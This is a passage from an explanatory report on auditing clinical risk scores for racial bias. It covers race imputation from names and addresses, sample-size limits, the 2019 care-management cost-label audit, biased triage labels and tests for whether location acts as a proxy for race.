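|---|---|---|---|---|
| True race | 9.4% | 10.0% | 0.94 | 31 |
| Most likely label | 10.4% | 6.8% | 0.65 | 50 |
| Weighted by probability | 9.95% | 7.7% | 0.77 | 32 |

Under both methods, the tool fails the four-fifths rule, and group B appears to have the lower selection rate when its rate is actually higher. Weighting is more accurate, but it still assigns group B only 154 of its 200 selected patients.

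The error arises because the auditor assigns both groups the average selection rate of their district. In South that average is 6.8%, but the tool selects 8% of group B and 5% of group A. In North it selects 16% of group B and 10% of group A. Group B's rate is higher in both districts because more of group B is in need. An auditor who knows only the district can't see these differences, so the imputed gap between the groups reflects only the difference between North and South.

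So the alarm is wrong about selection rates, and a vendor with real data on race could easily refute it. Yet it leads the auditor to South, where the tool misses half the people in need. The weighted recall gap, which requires knowing who is in need, is almost exactly right. Within each district, the tool finds the same share of people in need in both groups, so the district's average recall is correct for each group.

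That accuracy depends on the fault being geographic. The tool that ignores location and fails group B equally in both districts has the same true recall gap, but weighting by district would show a gap of only 12 points, because the tool treats neighbours differently even though they have the same imputed race. An auditor who imputes race from location will tend to find failures tied to location and understate those tied to race, although the audit is meant to distinguish them. Surnames help because they differ between neighbours.

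The direction of the error is hard to predict in general. According to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025), earlier work found that weighting systematically understates disparities when errors in predicted race are correlated with the outcome. In the town, weighting overstates group B's disadvantage because group B has the higher selection rate within each district. If group B had the lower rate, weighting would understate its disadvantage.

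### Imputed race in a real pricing audit

Xin and colleagues compared imputed race with self-reported race using North Carolina's voter file, which also contains names and addresses. They matched about 1.85 million voters to car insurance quotes for a standard driver. The quotes varied only by ZIP code, age and gender, so any racial difference had to come through those three. Quoted premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters when the researchers used self-reported race, and $3.42 higher when they assigned each voter the most likely race according to BIFSG.

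Two effects changed the measured difference in premiums in opposite directions. The first was mixing, where the method put people in the wrong group. Of the people it labelled Black, 74% had reported being Black and most of the others were white. It also labelled 140,072 Black voters as white, nearly a third of all Black voters in the data. If every voter had the average premium of their true group, the people labelled Black would pay $2.08 more than the true white average and the people labelled white would pay $0.37 more. Mixing alone would therefore shrink the difference from $2.66 to $1.71.

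But the mistakes were systematic. They were larger in ZIP codes where one race predominated, and they remained correlated with premiums after the researchers allowed for local racial make-up, income, poverty and unemployment. This is probably because the method tends to give people the label of the local majority, so the group labelled Black includes too many residents of mostly Black ZIP codes and too few Black residents of mostly white ones. If premiums are higher in the mostly Black ZIP codes, the measured difference in premiums grows, much as the difference does when the town's auditor counts all of South as group B.

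Adjusting for age, gender and local economic conditions lowered both figures, to $1.74 with reported race and $2.27 with imputed race, but a gap remained. For Asian voters, imputation instead reduced the unadjusted figure, from $2.04 to $1.77. Xin and colleagues conclude that regulators should treat such tests as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination. That seems right for hospitals too, although the sizes of these errors are specific to car insurance in one state.

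### Estimates built for the audit

For an audit of selection rates, an imputation method has to get the racial make-up of the selected patients right, even if it gets some individuals wrong. In the town, group B makes up 60% of South's patients but 71% of those the tool selects there (120 of 170). In North the figures are 6.7% and 10.3%. An auditor who learned group B's share of the selected patients in each area, perhaps by surveying a sample of them, would recover the correct total of 200 selections for group B.

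In *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a training method. Someone who holds data on race trains a model to estimate it from other features, and the estimates must be right on average among the people whom a later tool might misjudge. Others can then use the estimates without seeing anyone's race. They proved that the true probability of belonging to a group, given all the features, yields exact error rates if race and the outcome are independent given those features. It yields exact selection rates even without that condition, provided the tool uses only those features. The town's auditor gets the wrong answer because the tool uses health data, while the race estimates use only the district.

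The researchers tested the method on census survey data from New York State, with tasks such as predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. They used the estimates to train models with similar error rates for white and non-white people. These models did almost as well as models trained with actual race. Their error gap between the two groups was about 0.3 percentage points wider, and their overall error rate was about one percentage point higher. Models trained with yes-or-no guesses about race did worse, as expected, since such guesses treat a 60% probability as certainty. The new method failed on some tasks, but the researchers could detect every failure during training. To use the method, a hospital would still need a suitable dataset that includes true race.

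McCartan and colleagues take another route with a method called BIRDiE, which compares surnames within the same area. Suppose that in South the tool selects 7.4% of patients whose surnames are 80% group B, and 5.6% of patients whose surnames are 20% group B. If b and a are the two groups' selection rates there, then:

- 0.8b + 0.2a = 7.4%
- 0.2b + 0.8a = 5.6%

The solution is b = 8% and a = 5%, the true rates. This works if surnames have no connection with selection once race and area are known. The usual alternative is to assume that race has no connection with the outcome once surname and area are known, which *ℓBISG* (2026) describes as often less plausible. That assumption is odd for an audit because it rules out much of what the auditor is looking for. However, *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* argues that the bias from married surnames will persist with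 BIRDiE.

### Small groups and chance alarms

Even with perfect records, a small group can fail a fixed limit by chance. Suppose a tool selects patients from every group at a true rate of 10%, and a hospital has 100 patients in one group and many thousands in the other. The large group's measured rate will be very close to 10%, so the small group will fail the four-fifths rule if the tool selects seven or fewer of its members. This has a 21% chance of happening under the binomial distribution. With 1,000 patients in the smaller group, the chance of failing is under 2%. A hospital that checked ten groups of 100 would have about a 90% chance of at least one false alarm.

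A tool with a real problem can also pass by chance. If the true rate in the group of 100 were 7%, the tool would still pass about two times in five. An auditor would need roughly 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 8% and 10% at the usual 5% significance level, but Group B in the invented town has 2,000.

Recall is even harder to measure reliably, because it is calculated only from people in need. Group B has 320 of them. In a town a tenth of the size, it would have 32. With a true recall of 62.5%, the measured figure would then usually fall between 46% and 79%.

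Groups shrink quickly when an auditor combines characteristics, for example to look at older Black women. La Cava, Cohen and Aysola (2026), in *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act*, examined 198,823 emergency admissions at a large Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. Sorting them by sex, race, age and preferred language produced 270 groupings. They calculated that an auditor would need at least 175 patients per group to detect a difference between outcome rates of 20% and 50%. Every group defined by a single characteristic was large enough, but only about 65% of the groups defined by all four were. Only 20% of those four-characteristic groups were large enough to detect a difference between 40% and 50%.

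Their standard is strict. With an 80% chance of detection and 5% significance, detecting the larger difference would take about 40 patients per group, but the smaller one would still take nearly 400. The differences they chose are large compared with the two-point gap between 8% and 10%. Few hospitals have eight years of records from a department that busy, and an auditor who pools several years may be mixing results from different versions of the tool. A small group's result is more useful with a range around it, which shows whether a pass means the tool treats the group well or only that the group is small.

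### Thinner records for poorer patients

Clinical information can also be missing more often for some groups than for others, and then the tool itself performs unevenly. The childhood asthma study linked poverty to missing records and higher error rates, but its figures come from few children. Researchers at a Mayo Clinic practice in Minnesota ranked families by the value and size of their homes. Ratings of asthma severity were missing for 9 of the 22 children in the poorest quarter (41%) and 24 of the other 102 (24%). Other gaps were wider. Smoking status, for example, was missing for 73% of the poorest children and 38% of the rest.

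The researchers then tested two models that predict asthma attacks over the next year. In the first, the balanced error rate was 0.53 for the poorest quarter of children and 0.39 for the others, which gives the ratio of 1.35. In the second, the ratio was 1.25. Most of the difference between the groups came from missed cases. The first model identified 38% of the poorest children who went on to have an attack, compared with 59% of the others.

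That 38% is three children out of eight. If the model had caught one more, recall would have been 50% and the ratio of error rates would have fallen from 1.35 to about 1.19. The researchers call the study exploratory, and it doesn't prove that the missing records caused the errors. But the mechanism is plausible, because a model can't use a severity rating that nobody wrote down. An auditor with more patients could test that explanation by comparing recall for the poorest children and the others, using only complete records. If the gap nearly disappeared, better record-keeping would be a promising remedy.

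## Checking what the score was trained to predict

Complete records will not rescue an audit if the label itself is wrong. In the invented town, a tool that missed 170 people looked perfect because the label omitted the same people. An auditor can catch such an error only with evidence from outside the label. The audit has four steps:

1. State the programme's goal without mentioning any data field, for example "find the patients whom extra nursing would help most".
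2. Find a measure of that goal that depends as little as possible on how much care people received.
3. Compare that measure between groups among patients with the same score.
4. Train new versions of the tool on other labels and see whom they select.

The comparison at equal scores is a calibration check against a different outcome from the one the developer used. Obermeyer and colleagues audited the care-management score in much this way in 2019.

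### One score checked against two outcomes

The data covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. 6,079 identified themselves as Black and 43,539 as white with no other race or ethnicity. All of them had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the results. Commercial plans covered 71%, and Medicare, the public programme mainly for people over 65, covered the rest.

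The researchers had each patient's score, spending in the following year and medical records, so they could check the score against both cost and health. Black and white patients with similar scores had similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 on average in the following year and white patients cost $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked calibration only against cost, which the developer had trained the score to predict, would have approved the tool.

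The same score did badly as a measure of health. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%.

A count of illnesses depends on doctors having diagnosed them, so the researchers also looked at measurements such as blood pressure and blood tests. At the same score, Black patients had worse diabetes, poorer kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over several months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier medical studies, the blood pressure difference would raise the death rate by 7.6% and the blood sugar difference by 30%.

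The score could predict cost accurately and still misjudge health because equally ill patients at the hospital did not all generate the same spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients. When the researchers held the specific illnesses constant, the gap was $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

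Comparing average spending would have hidden this, because spending on Black patients was 12% higher overall than on white patients. But Black patients had 58% more active illnesses.

Obermeyer and colleagues could not say how much each cause contributed. They point to the practical obstacles that poorer patients face, distrust of the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

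The researchers ran a simulation to see how the bias affected enrolment. They took the white patient just above the cut-off and the Black patient just below it, and if the Black patient had more chronic illnesses, they swapped the two. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of the group above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the size of the gap, but it does not forecast what a real tool would achieve, because the simulation compared patients' actual illnesses, which a tool would have to predict.

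The four-fifths rule would have identified the wrong group as disadvantaged here. Black patients made up about 12% of the records but 17.7% of those above the cut-off, so their selection rate was about 4.5%, compared with 2.8% for white patients. The ratio of the white rate to the Black rate is 0.63, which the rule would treat as adverse impact on white patients. In the corrected simulation, the ratio falls to about 0.16.

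### Training on other labels

Next, the researchers trained three models of their own, using the same method and leaving out race. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. They trained the models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table shows the results for the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

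| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting its own label, but the differences were modest. The model trained on chronic conditions captured 18.2% of avoidable costs, almost as much as the model trained on total cost. The racial makeup of the selected group varied far more, with nearly twice as many Black patients under one label as under another. A developer who compared only predictive performance might think the choice of label hardly mattered.

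Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, since one aim of care management is to save money. It was also normal in the industry. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But care-management programmes don't reduce every kind of cost. They work mainly by preventing sudden deterioration that ends in an emergency visit or hospital stay, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Even a health system whose only aim was to save money would therefore have had grounds to predict avoidable cost instead. Doing so would have raised the share of Black patients from 14.1% to 21.0%.

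The hospital's doctors did little to correct the bias, although they could consider patients well below the automatic cut-off. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same number from each percentile of the score but picked them at random, the figure would have been 18.3%. Obermeyer and colleagues interpret the difference as a small correction by doctors, but their significance test gave a p-value of 0.83, so it could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each percentile would have given 26.9%. An auditor should therefore not assume that human review will make up for a poor label.

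The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished the analysis. When they shared the results, the manufacturer repeated the test on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The two teams then kept the model's features and training process but replaced the label with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758, and no one had to add race to the model or statistically correct for it.

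### Why a bad label is worse where care is scarce

This audit exposed a faulty label. It did not show that the tool used patients' addresses, which are not among the features Obermeyer and colleagues list. They mention geography only as one of several reasons poor patients may get less care. So the case is not evidence that location stood in for race in that tool, although reports on location bias could easily cite its numbers as if it were.

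The good calibration for cost also doesn't rule out a role for location in other tools. If a developer adds ZIP codes to a model that predicts spending, the model can use them to predict spending more accurately. It will still look well calibrated for cost, even if the ZIP codes push sick people down the list.

The same problem affects any group that gets less care than it needs, whatever its race. Obermeyer (2024) argued in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, written testimony for the US Senate Finance Committee, that health systems also spend less on poorer, rural and less-educated patients than on others with the same conditions. The residents of a district with few clinics are another such group. If most of them are Black, the tool will disadvantage Black patients through their district as well as through anything that also affects Black patients in other districts.

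Scarce care can distort both the features, because some illnesses go unrecorded, and the label, because patients cost less per recorded illness. A model that can identify the district will combine the two errors.

Suppose two patients in the invented town, one in North and one in South, each have five chronic illnesses. Doctors have recorded all five for the North patient but only four for the South patient. Average spending is $2,750 per recorded illness in North and $1,750 in South. At every level of recorded illness, three-quarters of the patients live in North, so the town's average is $2,500.

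| Model | Patient in North | Patient in South | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses recorded illnesses only | $12,500 | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Uses recorded illnesses and district | $13,750 | $7,000 | $6,750 |

The first model underrates the patient in South because of the missing diagnosis. The second predicts spending better in both districts but makes that patient's position much worse. Under the first model, a patient in North with only three illnesses would score $7,500 and rank behind the patient in South, who has five. Under the second, the patient in North would score $8,250 and rank ahead.

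Removing the district would reverse this change in the ranking but would not fix the first error. Replacing the label with a count of recorded illnesses would remove the spending error, but the model would still miss the fifth illness in South. A health system with both problems may have to change the label, the features and the way it collects records.

### When an extra feature makes a score worse

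Extra data can make a risk score worse, although developers often assume it can only help because a model can ignore whatever is useless. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when the error in the label is systematic, as in label bias, a feature can improve predictions of the label but worsen predictions of the outcome that matters. If the error is purely random, more information still improves the score in general.

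Their main example is policing. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If where people live has little effect on how often they offend, the one in that neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. Yet that person is also more likely to be arrested again, so a model trained to predict arrests will use the neighbourhood to raise their score when it should lower it.

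Where medical care is scarce, fewer illnesses are diagnosed and recorded. If two patients have the same recorded illnesses, the one in the poorly served district probably has more undiagnosed illness. But that patient will probably cost less next year, so a model trained to predict spending will give them a lower score when they should get a higher one.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a test for when a score should leave out a new feature. It should do so if, among patients who are alike on all the other features, the new feature goes with a higher label but lower true need, or the reverse. They prove that, for scores that are linear in the new feature, leaving it out then reduces the average squared error in predicting true need. The result also holds if the new feature is unrelated to true need once the others are known.

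Their general theorem covers other kinds of scores as well. In simplified form:

error with the feature − error without it = V − 2C

Here "error" is the average squared difference between the score and true need. V is the variance of the fuller score among patients who are alike on the other features, and it measures how much the new feature moves the scores. C is the covariance between the fuller score and true need among those same patients, and it measures whether the new feature moves the scores towards true need. V is never negative, so a feature that moves the scores in the wrong direction must increase the error. A feature that moves them in the right direction can also increase the error if it moves them too far, which happens whenever C is positive but less than half of V.

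The town can serve as a check. Take all patients with four recorded illnesses, and suppose that those in North really have four and those in South have five. To compare spending with illness, divide predicted spending by the town's average of $2,500 per illness:

- Without the district, the model predicts 4 illnesses for everyone. It is right in North and off by 1 in South, where a quarter of these patients live, so the average squared error is 0.25.
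- With the district, it predicts 4.4 in North and 2.8 in South. The errors are 0.4 and 2.2, and the average squared error is 1.33.
- V is 0.48 and C is −0.30, so V − 2C is 1.08, which is exactly the increase from 0.25 to 1.33.

C is difficult to determine because it depends on true need. A developer can calculate how a feature relates to the label from the data, but usually has to make assumptions about how it relates to true need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a smaller group of people, even if the group is too small to train a model. For the town, this could mean offering a full health check to a random sample of patients in each district. If that is impossible, a developer can try a range of plausible assumptions and see whether the decision to drop the feature changes. The researchers did this with 25,918 felony arrests in one US county. Adding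 a marker for heavily policed areas improved predictions of simulated offending under some assumptions and worsened them under others.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also returned to care management, using a synthetic version of the 2019 data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future cost, one using all 150 available predictors, including past spending, age, sex and race, and the other using only the 128 that described current health. They then counted how many of the patients selected by each model had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. For any number of places in the programme, using the smaller model enrolled more of these patients and more Black patients.

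So dropping features can partly make up for a bad label, which is useful to a health system that has no better label. But the comparison removed 22 predictors at once, and past spending may have caused most of the harm. The data also had no neighbourhood variable. The result is a reason to test an address before using it in a model of spending, but it doesn't show that an address would cause the same harm.

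### When the label is a nurse's decision

Some emergency triage models, such as the tool Levin and colleagues describe, learn from what happened to patients later. Others learn to reproduce the severity level that a nurse assigned, so high accuracy means only that the model agrees with the nurses' decisions.

Nurses often assign the wrong triage level. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million visits in which about 33% of the most urgent cases, levels 1 and 2, were given the wrong level. Black men were 41% more likely than white women to be given too low a priority. Errors are even more common for children with behavioural health symptoms, according to HealthDay's *Over-, Undertriage in ED Common for Children With Behavioral Health Symptoms* (2026). Hoffmann and colleagues examined 78,411 visits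 by these children to 15 US emergency departments. Where the data were complete, nurses had chosen the right level for 34.4% of visits, a level that was too urgent for 57.1%, and one that was not urgent enough for 8.5%. PECARN's *Not All Kids Are Triaged Equally*, a summary of the same study, adds that nurses were more likely to underestimate the needs of children from Hispanic, Black and Spanish-speaking families.

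A model with enough data could average out many of the nurses' errors if they were random, but it will learn errors that fall more heavily on one group. Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage*, showed this for sex. They trained four language models on real emergency department records, then changed only the references to the patient's sex in the triage notes. The models rated women as less severely ill than men with identical conditions.

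An auditor can check such a label by using a computer to apply the written triage rules to the same patients. A 2026 study did this for 1.4 million visits to two adult and two paediatric US emergency departments between 2011 and 2025. The researchers built an algorithm that applies the Emergency Severity Index criteria, checking for the urgent symptoms and dangerous vital signs that separate level 2 from level 3. They then took patients whom the algorithm had placed at the same level and compared the levels that nurses gave to different racial and ethnic groups. Obermeyer and colleagues had done the reverse, comparing the health of patients who received the same score from the tool.

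The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is a sensible place to look, because it largely decides who waits. But the algorithm can use only what staff wrote down. If a nurse asks fewer questions of a patient who speaks little English, an urgent symptom may never enter the record, and the algorithm will also assign a level that is too low. The comparison would then understate the bias. It could also overstate the bias if nurses see legitimate signs, such as pallor or laboured breathing, that the record doesn't capture and that differ between the groups.

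An experiment can avoid both problems by showing different nurses the same case. *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026) filmed separate versions of four cases with a white, a Black and a Hispanic actor, and randomly assigned nurses to one version of each case. Nurses gave too low a priority to 18% of white, 22% of Black and 24% of Hispanic actors. After adjusting for the case, the nurse and other factors, the odds of this error were 1.68 times as high for Hispanic actors as for white actors (95% confidence interval 1.002 to 2.82) and 1.53 times as high for Black actors as for white actors (0.91 to 2.56).

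The evidence from this experiment is weak. The first interval barely excludes 1, the second includes it, and only 191 of the 805 invited nurses took part. Still, both estimates are in the same direction as those from the studies of real visits. They suggest that at least some of the difference in those studies may come from nurses' judgement rather than from the patients' conditions.

Later outcomes are a better label for emergency triage, but some depend less on human decisions than others. Death and emergency surgery involve little staff discretion, while hospital admission depends partly on beds, insurance and whether the patient has someone at home. Triage can also change the outcome. If a nurse sends a patient straight to a doctor, the patient may avoid intensive care, and the case will then look less urgent in the record than it was. An auditor who has several outcomes should compare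 the groups on each. Auditors should check the features just as carefully. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) draws on the 2019 audit to warn that insurance, past emergency visits, access to primary care and unstable housing can help predict patients' outcomes but also encode unequal treatment.

### Diagnosis, need and benefit

The 2019 audit compared only Black and white patients, and its detailed results come from one academic hospital. The manufacturer replicated the finding of bias in a national sample about 75 times as large, which addresses much of the concern about relying on one hospital. But that sample included only people with commercial insurance, so we can learn little from either dataset about patients on Medicaid or without insurance, who may face larger obstacles to care.

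Another objection is that the audit's measure of health has the same weakness as cost, because patients have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. If Black patients see doctors less often than equally ill white patients, the count of chronic illnesses will understate their needs, and the true gap will be wider than 26.3%. This probably strengthens the finding that the score was biased. The objection is more serious for the remedy, because a tool trained on recorded illnesses will still miss people with unrecorded ones, and blood tests help only for patients who have had them.

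The hardest objection is that need and benefit can differ. A care-management programme should presumably enrol the people it can help most, and these may not be the sickest, although health systems assume they are. Suppose the programme lowers the yearly chance of an emergency admission from 60% to 55% for very ill patients and from 30% to 15% for moderately ill ones. Giving 100 places to the very ill would spare about 5 people an admission, while giving them to the moderately ill would spare about 15. Enrolling the sickest patients would therefore be the wrong choice here, even if the programme could measure illness perfectly.

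This is a good reason not to treat the number of chronic illnesses as the correct label. It doesn't justify using cost, which measures benefit no more directly and also reflects unequal access to care. Patients who have had little care may gain more from a nurse who arranges appointments, in which case the audit understates what Black patients lost. But a programme built around clinic visits may do little for someone who can't reach the clinic. The audit can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it measured how ill patients were and not how much the programme helped them.

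If more patients qualify than a health system can enrol, it could find out by choosing among them by lottery for a year. It would then compare later admissions between those who got a place and those who didn't, in each racial group and each district. The lottery wouldn't leave more patients without a place, since the system can't enrol everyone anyway. It would need many patients, though, and some clinicians would object to leaving out a patient they thought was in obvious need.

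### Since the 2019 audit

Later work suggests that changing the label is necessary but may not be enough. The UC Davis score doesn't predict spending, yet it still underestimated later hospital use in the least healthy areas. The score was wrong about the outcome it was trained to predict, which suggests that the features or the model also contributed to the error.

Scores based on cost remained in use after the 2019 findings. In the 2024 testimony, Obermeyer told senators that many of the biased algorithms were still in use and that many developers described a prediction of cost as a prediction of "health risks" or "health needs". In June 2026, Obermeyer discussed how far the industry had come since 2019 in KFF's podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?*

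The testimony proposes that public insurance programmes pay for an algorithm only if the developer states plainly what the algorithm predicts and it does so accurately in independent data, both overall and in protected groups. Buyers would not need to inspect the features or the model, so developers could keep their trade secrets. Obermeyer has an interest in this proposal because he co-founded Dandelion Health, which offers a free service for such evaluations.

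The proposal would have caught the 2019 score's bias if a buyer had insisted on a prediction of health. It would be less effective against a developer who openly sold a prediction of cost, because the score predicted cost accurately for both groups. The buyer would still have to notice that cost was the wrong target. Because the evaluation uses only outputs, it could show that a score underestimates illness among Black patients, but not whether their addresses contributed to the error.

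## Testing whether location is doing the work of race

When an audit finds a gap between racial groups, people may suspect that the tool uses patients' addresses in place of their race. That suspicion combines three claims:

- Location predicts race.
- The tool uses location.
- The tool uses location because location predicts race.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because each can be true without the next. In a segregated city, location predicts race even if no tool uses it. A tool can use location without disadvantaging either racial group. A tool can also disadvantage a racial group through location even if it would use location just as much in a city where race and address were unrelated.

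### What counts as a proxy

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compared the definitions in earlier research and broke them down into seven elements. Applied to a ZIP code, they are:

| Element | Meaning | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The ZIP code predicts race | Predict race from the ZIP code |
| Proxy use | The ZIP code affects the tool's output | Change the ZIP code and rerun the tool |
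| Target unused | The tool does not use race itself | Check the inputs |
| Bottom-line impact | The output differs by race | Compare the groups |
| Consequential use | Using the ZIP code causes that difference | Remove the ZIP code and compare the groups again |
| Substitution | The tool uses the ZIP code because it cannot use race | Train the tool with and without race |
| Capacity-induced use | The tool uses the ZIP code because it predicts race | Break the link with race in the training data and retrain |

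Tschantz found no combination of elements that is clearly necessary and sufficient for proxy discrimination. The case for it grows as more elements hold, and hold more strongly. It is not enough that a feature can predict race and that the tool uses it. A genetic test for the sickle-cell variant predicts race, and a tool that predicts sickle-cell anaemia would rely on it heavily, but the test is much more closely connected with the disease than with race. Tschantz also doubts that anyone could ban proxies altogether, because almost every useful feature correlates at least weakly with race.

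Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, show how differently a bank could use ZIP codes:

- **Inferred use:** The bank lends only in mostly white ZIP codes, so the ZIP code replaces race.
- **Harmless use:** The bank lends in one mostly white and one mostly Black ZIP code, perhaps because both are suburban. The ZIP code affects the decision, but the bank's choice of ZIP codes has no connection with race.
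- **Masked use:** The bank favours mostly white ZIP codes but also makes offers to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and would probably decline. The offers then have no association with race, although the bank still sorts people by the racial make-up of their area.

A care-management tool could mask its use of location in the same way, by selecting healthy people in South who would probably turn down a place in the program. This would make the selection rates look better without helping anyone in need.

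An auditor who compares only the offers can't distinguish harmless from masked use. Datta and colleagues therefore look inside the program for a step that is strongly associated with race and also influences the output. They measure the two properties as follows:

association = 1 − [H(step | race) + H(race | step)] ÷ H(step, race)

influence = the chance that the output changes if one random person's result for the step replaces another's

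H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so H(step | race) is the uncertainty about the step that remains once race is known. The association is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. A step counts as a proxy only if it and race each predict the other. In the harmless example, a ZIP code predicts race, but race doesn't predict whether a ZIP code is on the bank's list, so the list is not a proxy.

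In the invented town, suppose that half the people in need are severely ill and half moderately ill, in both groups and both districts. The tool selects the severely ill everywhere but the moderately ill only in North. The district then has an association of 0.16 with group and an influence of 0.02. Both figures look small, and the influence is small because only 560 of the 10,000 patients are moderately ill. An auditor who ignored every proxy below some fixed level of influence could easily overlook the district, even though it accounts for all 170 people the tool misses.

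Datta and colleagues leave it to people to judge whether a particular use is acceptable. In one test, they removed gender from Japanese credit records and trained a decision tree. The tree first split applicants by whether they had a job. Having a job was more strongly associated with gender (0.020) than the final decision was (0.005). A lender might still defend that split as relevant to repayment.

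The method requires access to the program itself, which a vendor may refuse to give. As of 2017, it covered models such as decision trees and linear scores but not deep neural networks, and it could miss a proxy spread over many weak terms. Most hospitals will have to rely on simpler tests.

### Predicting group from location

The simplest test is to predict each patient's group from location alone. In the invented town, 60% of South's patients and 6.7% of North's are in group B. Guessing group A for everybody would be right 80% of the time, and guessing by district would be right 85% of the time. That small improvement understates the link between location and group, because most patients are in group A. Concordance allows for this by comparing random pairs made up of one patient from each group. District ranks the two patients correctly in 66% of pairs and ties in the 31% where both live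 in the same district, which gives a concordance of 0.81 if ties count as half.

An auditor should run this test on the patients the tool will rank. Tschantz imagines a correlation that is absent worldwide, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. A hospital in Atlanta therefore could not rely on a vendor's national figure alone.

Features can also reveal more together than separately. In Tschantz's example, the language a family speaks at home is a much better sign of immigration once you know which country they live in. Distance to the hospital, type of insurance and mode of arrival may combine similarly, so the auditor should test them together as well as one at a time.

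This test requires recorded race. Imputed race would make it circular, because the imputation already uses the address.

A strong link between location and race shows that location could stand in for race, but not that the tool uses it that way. A weak link can be more useful, because if people in need from both groups are spread across the districts in the same proportions, differences between districts cannot produce a gap in recall between the groups.

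### Comparing groups within districts

Next, the auditor compares the groups within each district. In the town, recall is the same for both groups in each district, so the whole 31-point gap comes from where people live. The share of people in need who live in South is 62.5 points higher in group B than in group A, and recall is 50 points lower in South. Multiplying the two gives the gap of 31.25 points.

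For the tool that ignores location and fails group B everywhere, the whole gap between groups remains within each district. A real tool may have some of both problems.

The comparison can't show that the tool uses addresses, because a tool with no location features could miss the same people if clinics in South kept poor records.

Adjusting for district can also hide the harm. A vendor could truthfully report that the racial gap disappears after this adjustment, even though the tool would still miss 120 people in need from group B. The vendor would be treating the difference between North and South as an acceptable explanation, which is what the audit is supposed to test. An auditor should report the within-district figure, which shows whether the tool treats neighbours from different groups alike, and also the town-wide figure, because only that shows whether the tool serves the two groups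 equally well.

Segregation also limits the comparison. If everyone in South belonged to group B and everyone in North to group A, there would be no neighbours from different groups to compare. The same problem can arise in a real city if the auditor uses very small areas, because nearly all the patients in an area may come from one group.

In other cases, breaking the results down exposes a problem. Datta and colleagues analysed the rule for promotions to lieutenant and captain in the New Haven firefighters' case. The association between race and eligibility was 0.044 for the rule as a whole, but 0.051 and 0.060 for the two ranks separately. Everyone who qualified for promotion to lieutenant was white. Rank and district therefore call for different treatment, because combining the ranks made the rule's association with race look weaker, whereas the town's tool looks fair when its districts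 are separated.

### Removing or shuffling location

An auditor can test whether the tool's use of location causes the gap by removing location. Tschantz distinguishes two versions of this experiment. In one, the auditor changes the data but keeps the existing model, which tests what that model does with location. In the other, the developer trains a new model without location, which tests whether training still produces the gap.

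Suppose the town's auditor keeps the model unchanged but shuffles the districts, so that each patient has a 75% chance of being listed in North and a 25% chance of South, wherever they live. The tool still selects all the severely ill, and now selects an average of 75% of the moderately ill in each group. Average recall is 87.5% for both groups. The gap disappears, so the tool's use of the district was causing it.

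The way the auditor removes location can affect the result. Recording everyone as living in North would raise recall to 100% and require 1,120 places, while recording everyone as living in South would lower recall to 50%. Both would close the gap, but with very different effects on patients. Leaving the field blank might make a real tool fail or fall back on a default value.

Retraining without location often gives a less clear answer, because the new model can reconstruct location from other variables. Suppose the town's developer removes the district, but distance to the hospital and type of insurance identify it correctly for 90% of patients in each district. The new model selects the moderately ill patients it classifies as North and rejects those it classifies as South. Recall is then 95% in North and 55% in South. This gives 90% for group A and 65% for group B, so the gap falls only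 from 31 points to 25.

Datta and colleagues found an example in US census data. They removed gender and trained a decision tree to predict who earned more than $50,000. The tree split first on relationship status, which usually revealed gender because its values included "husband" and "wife".

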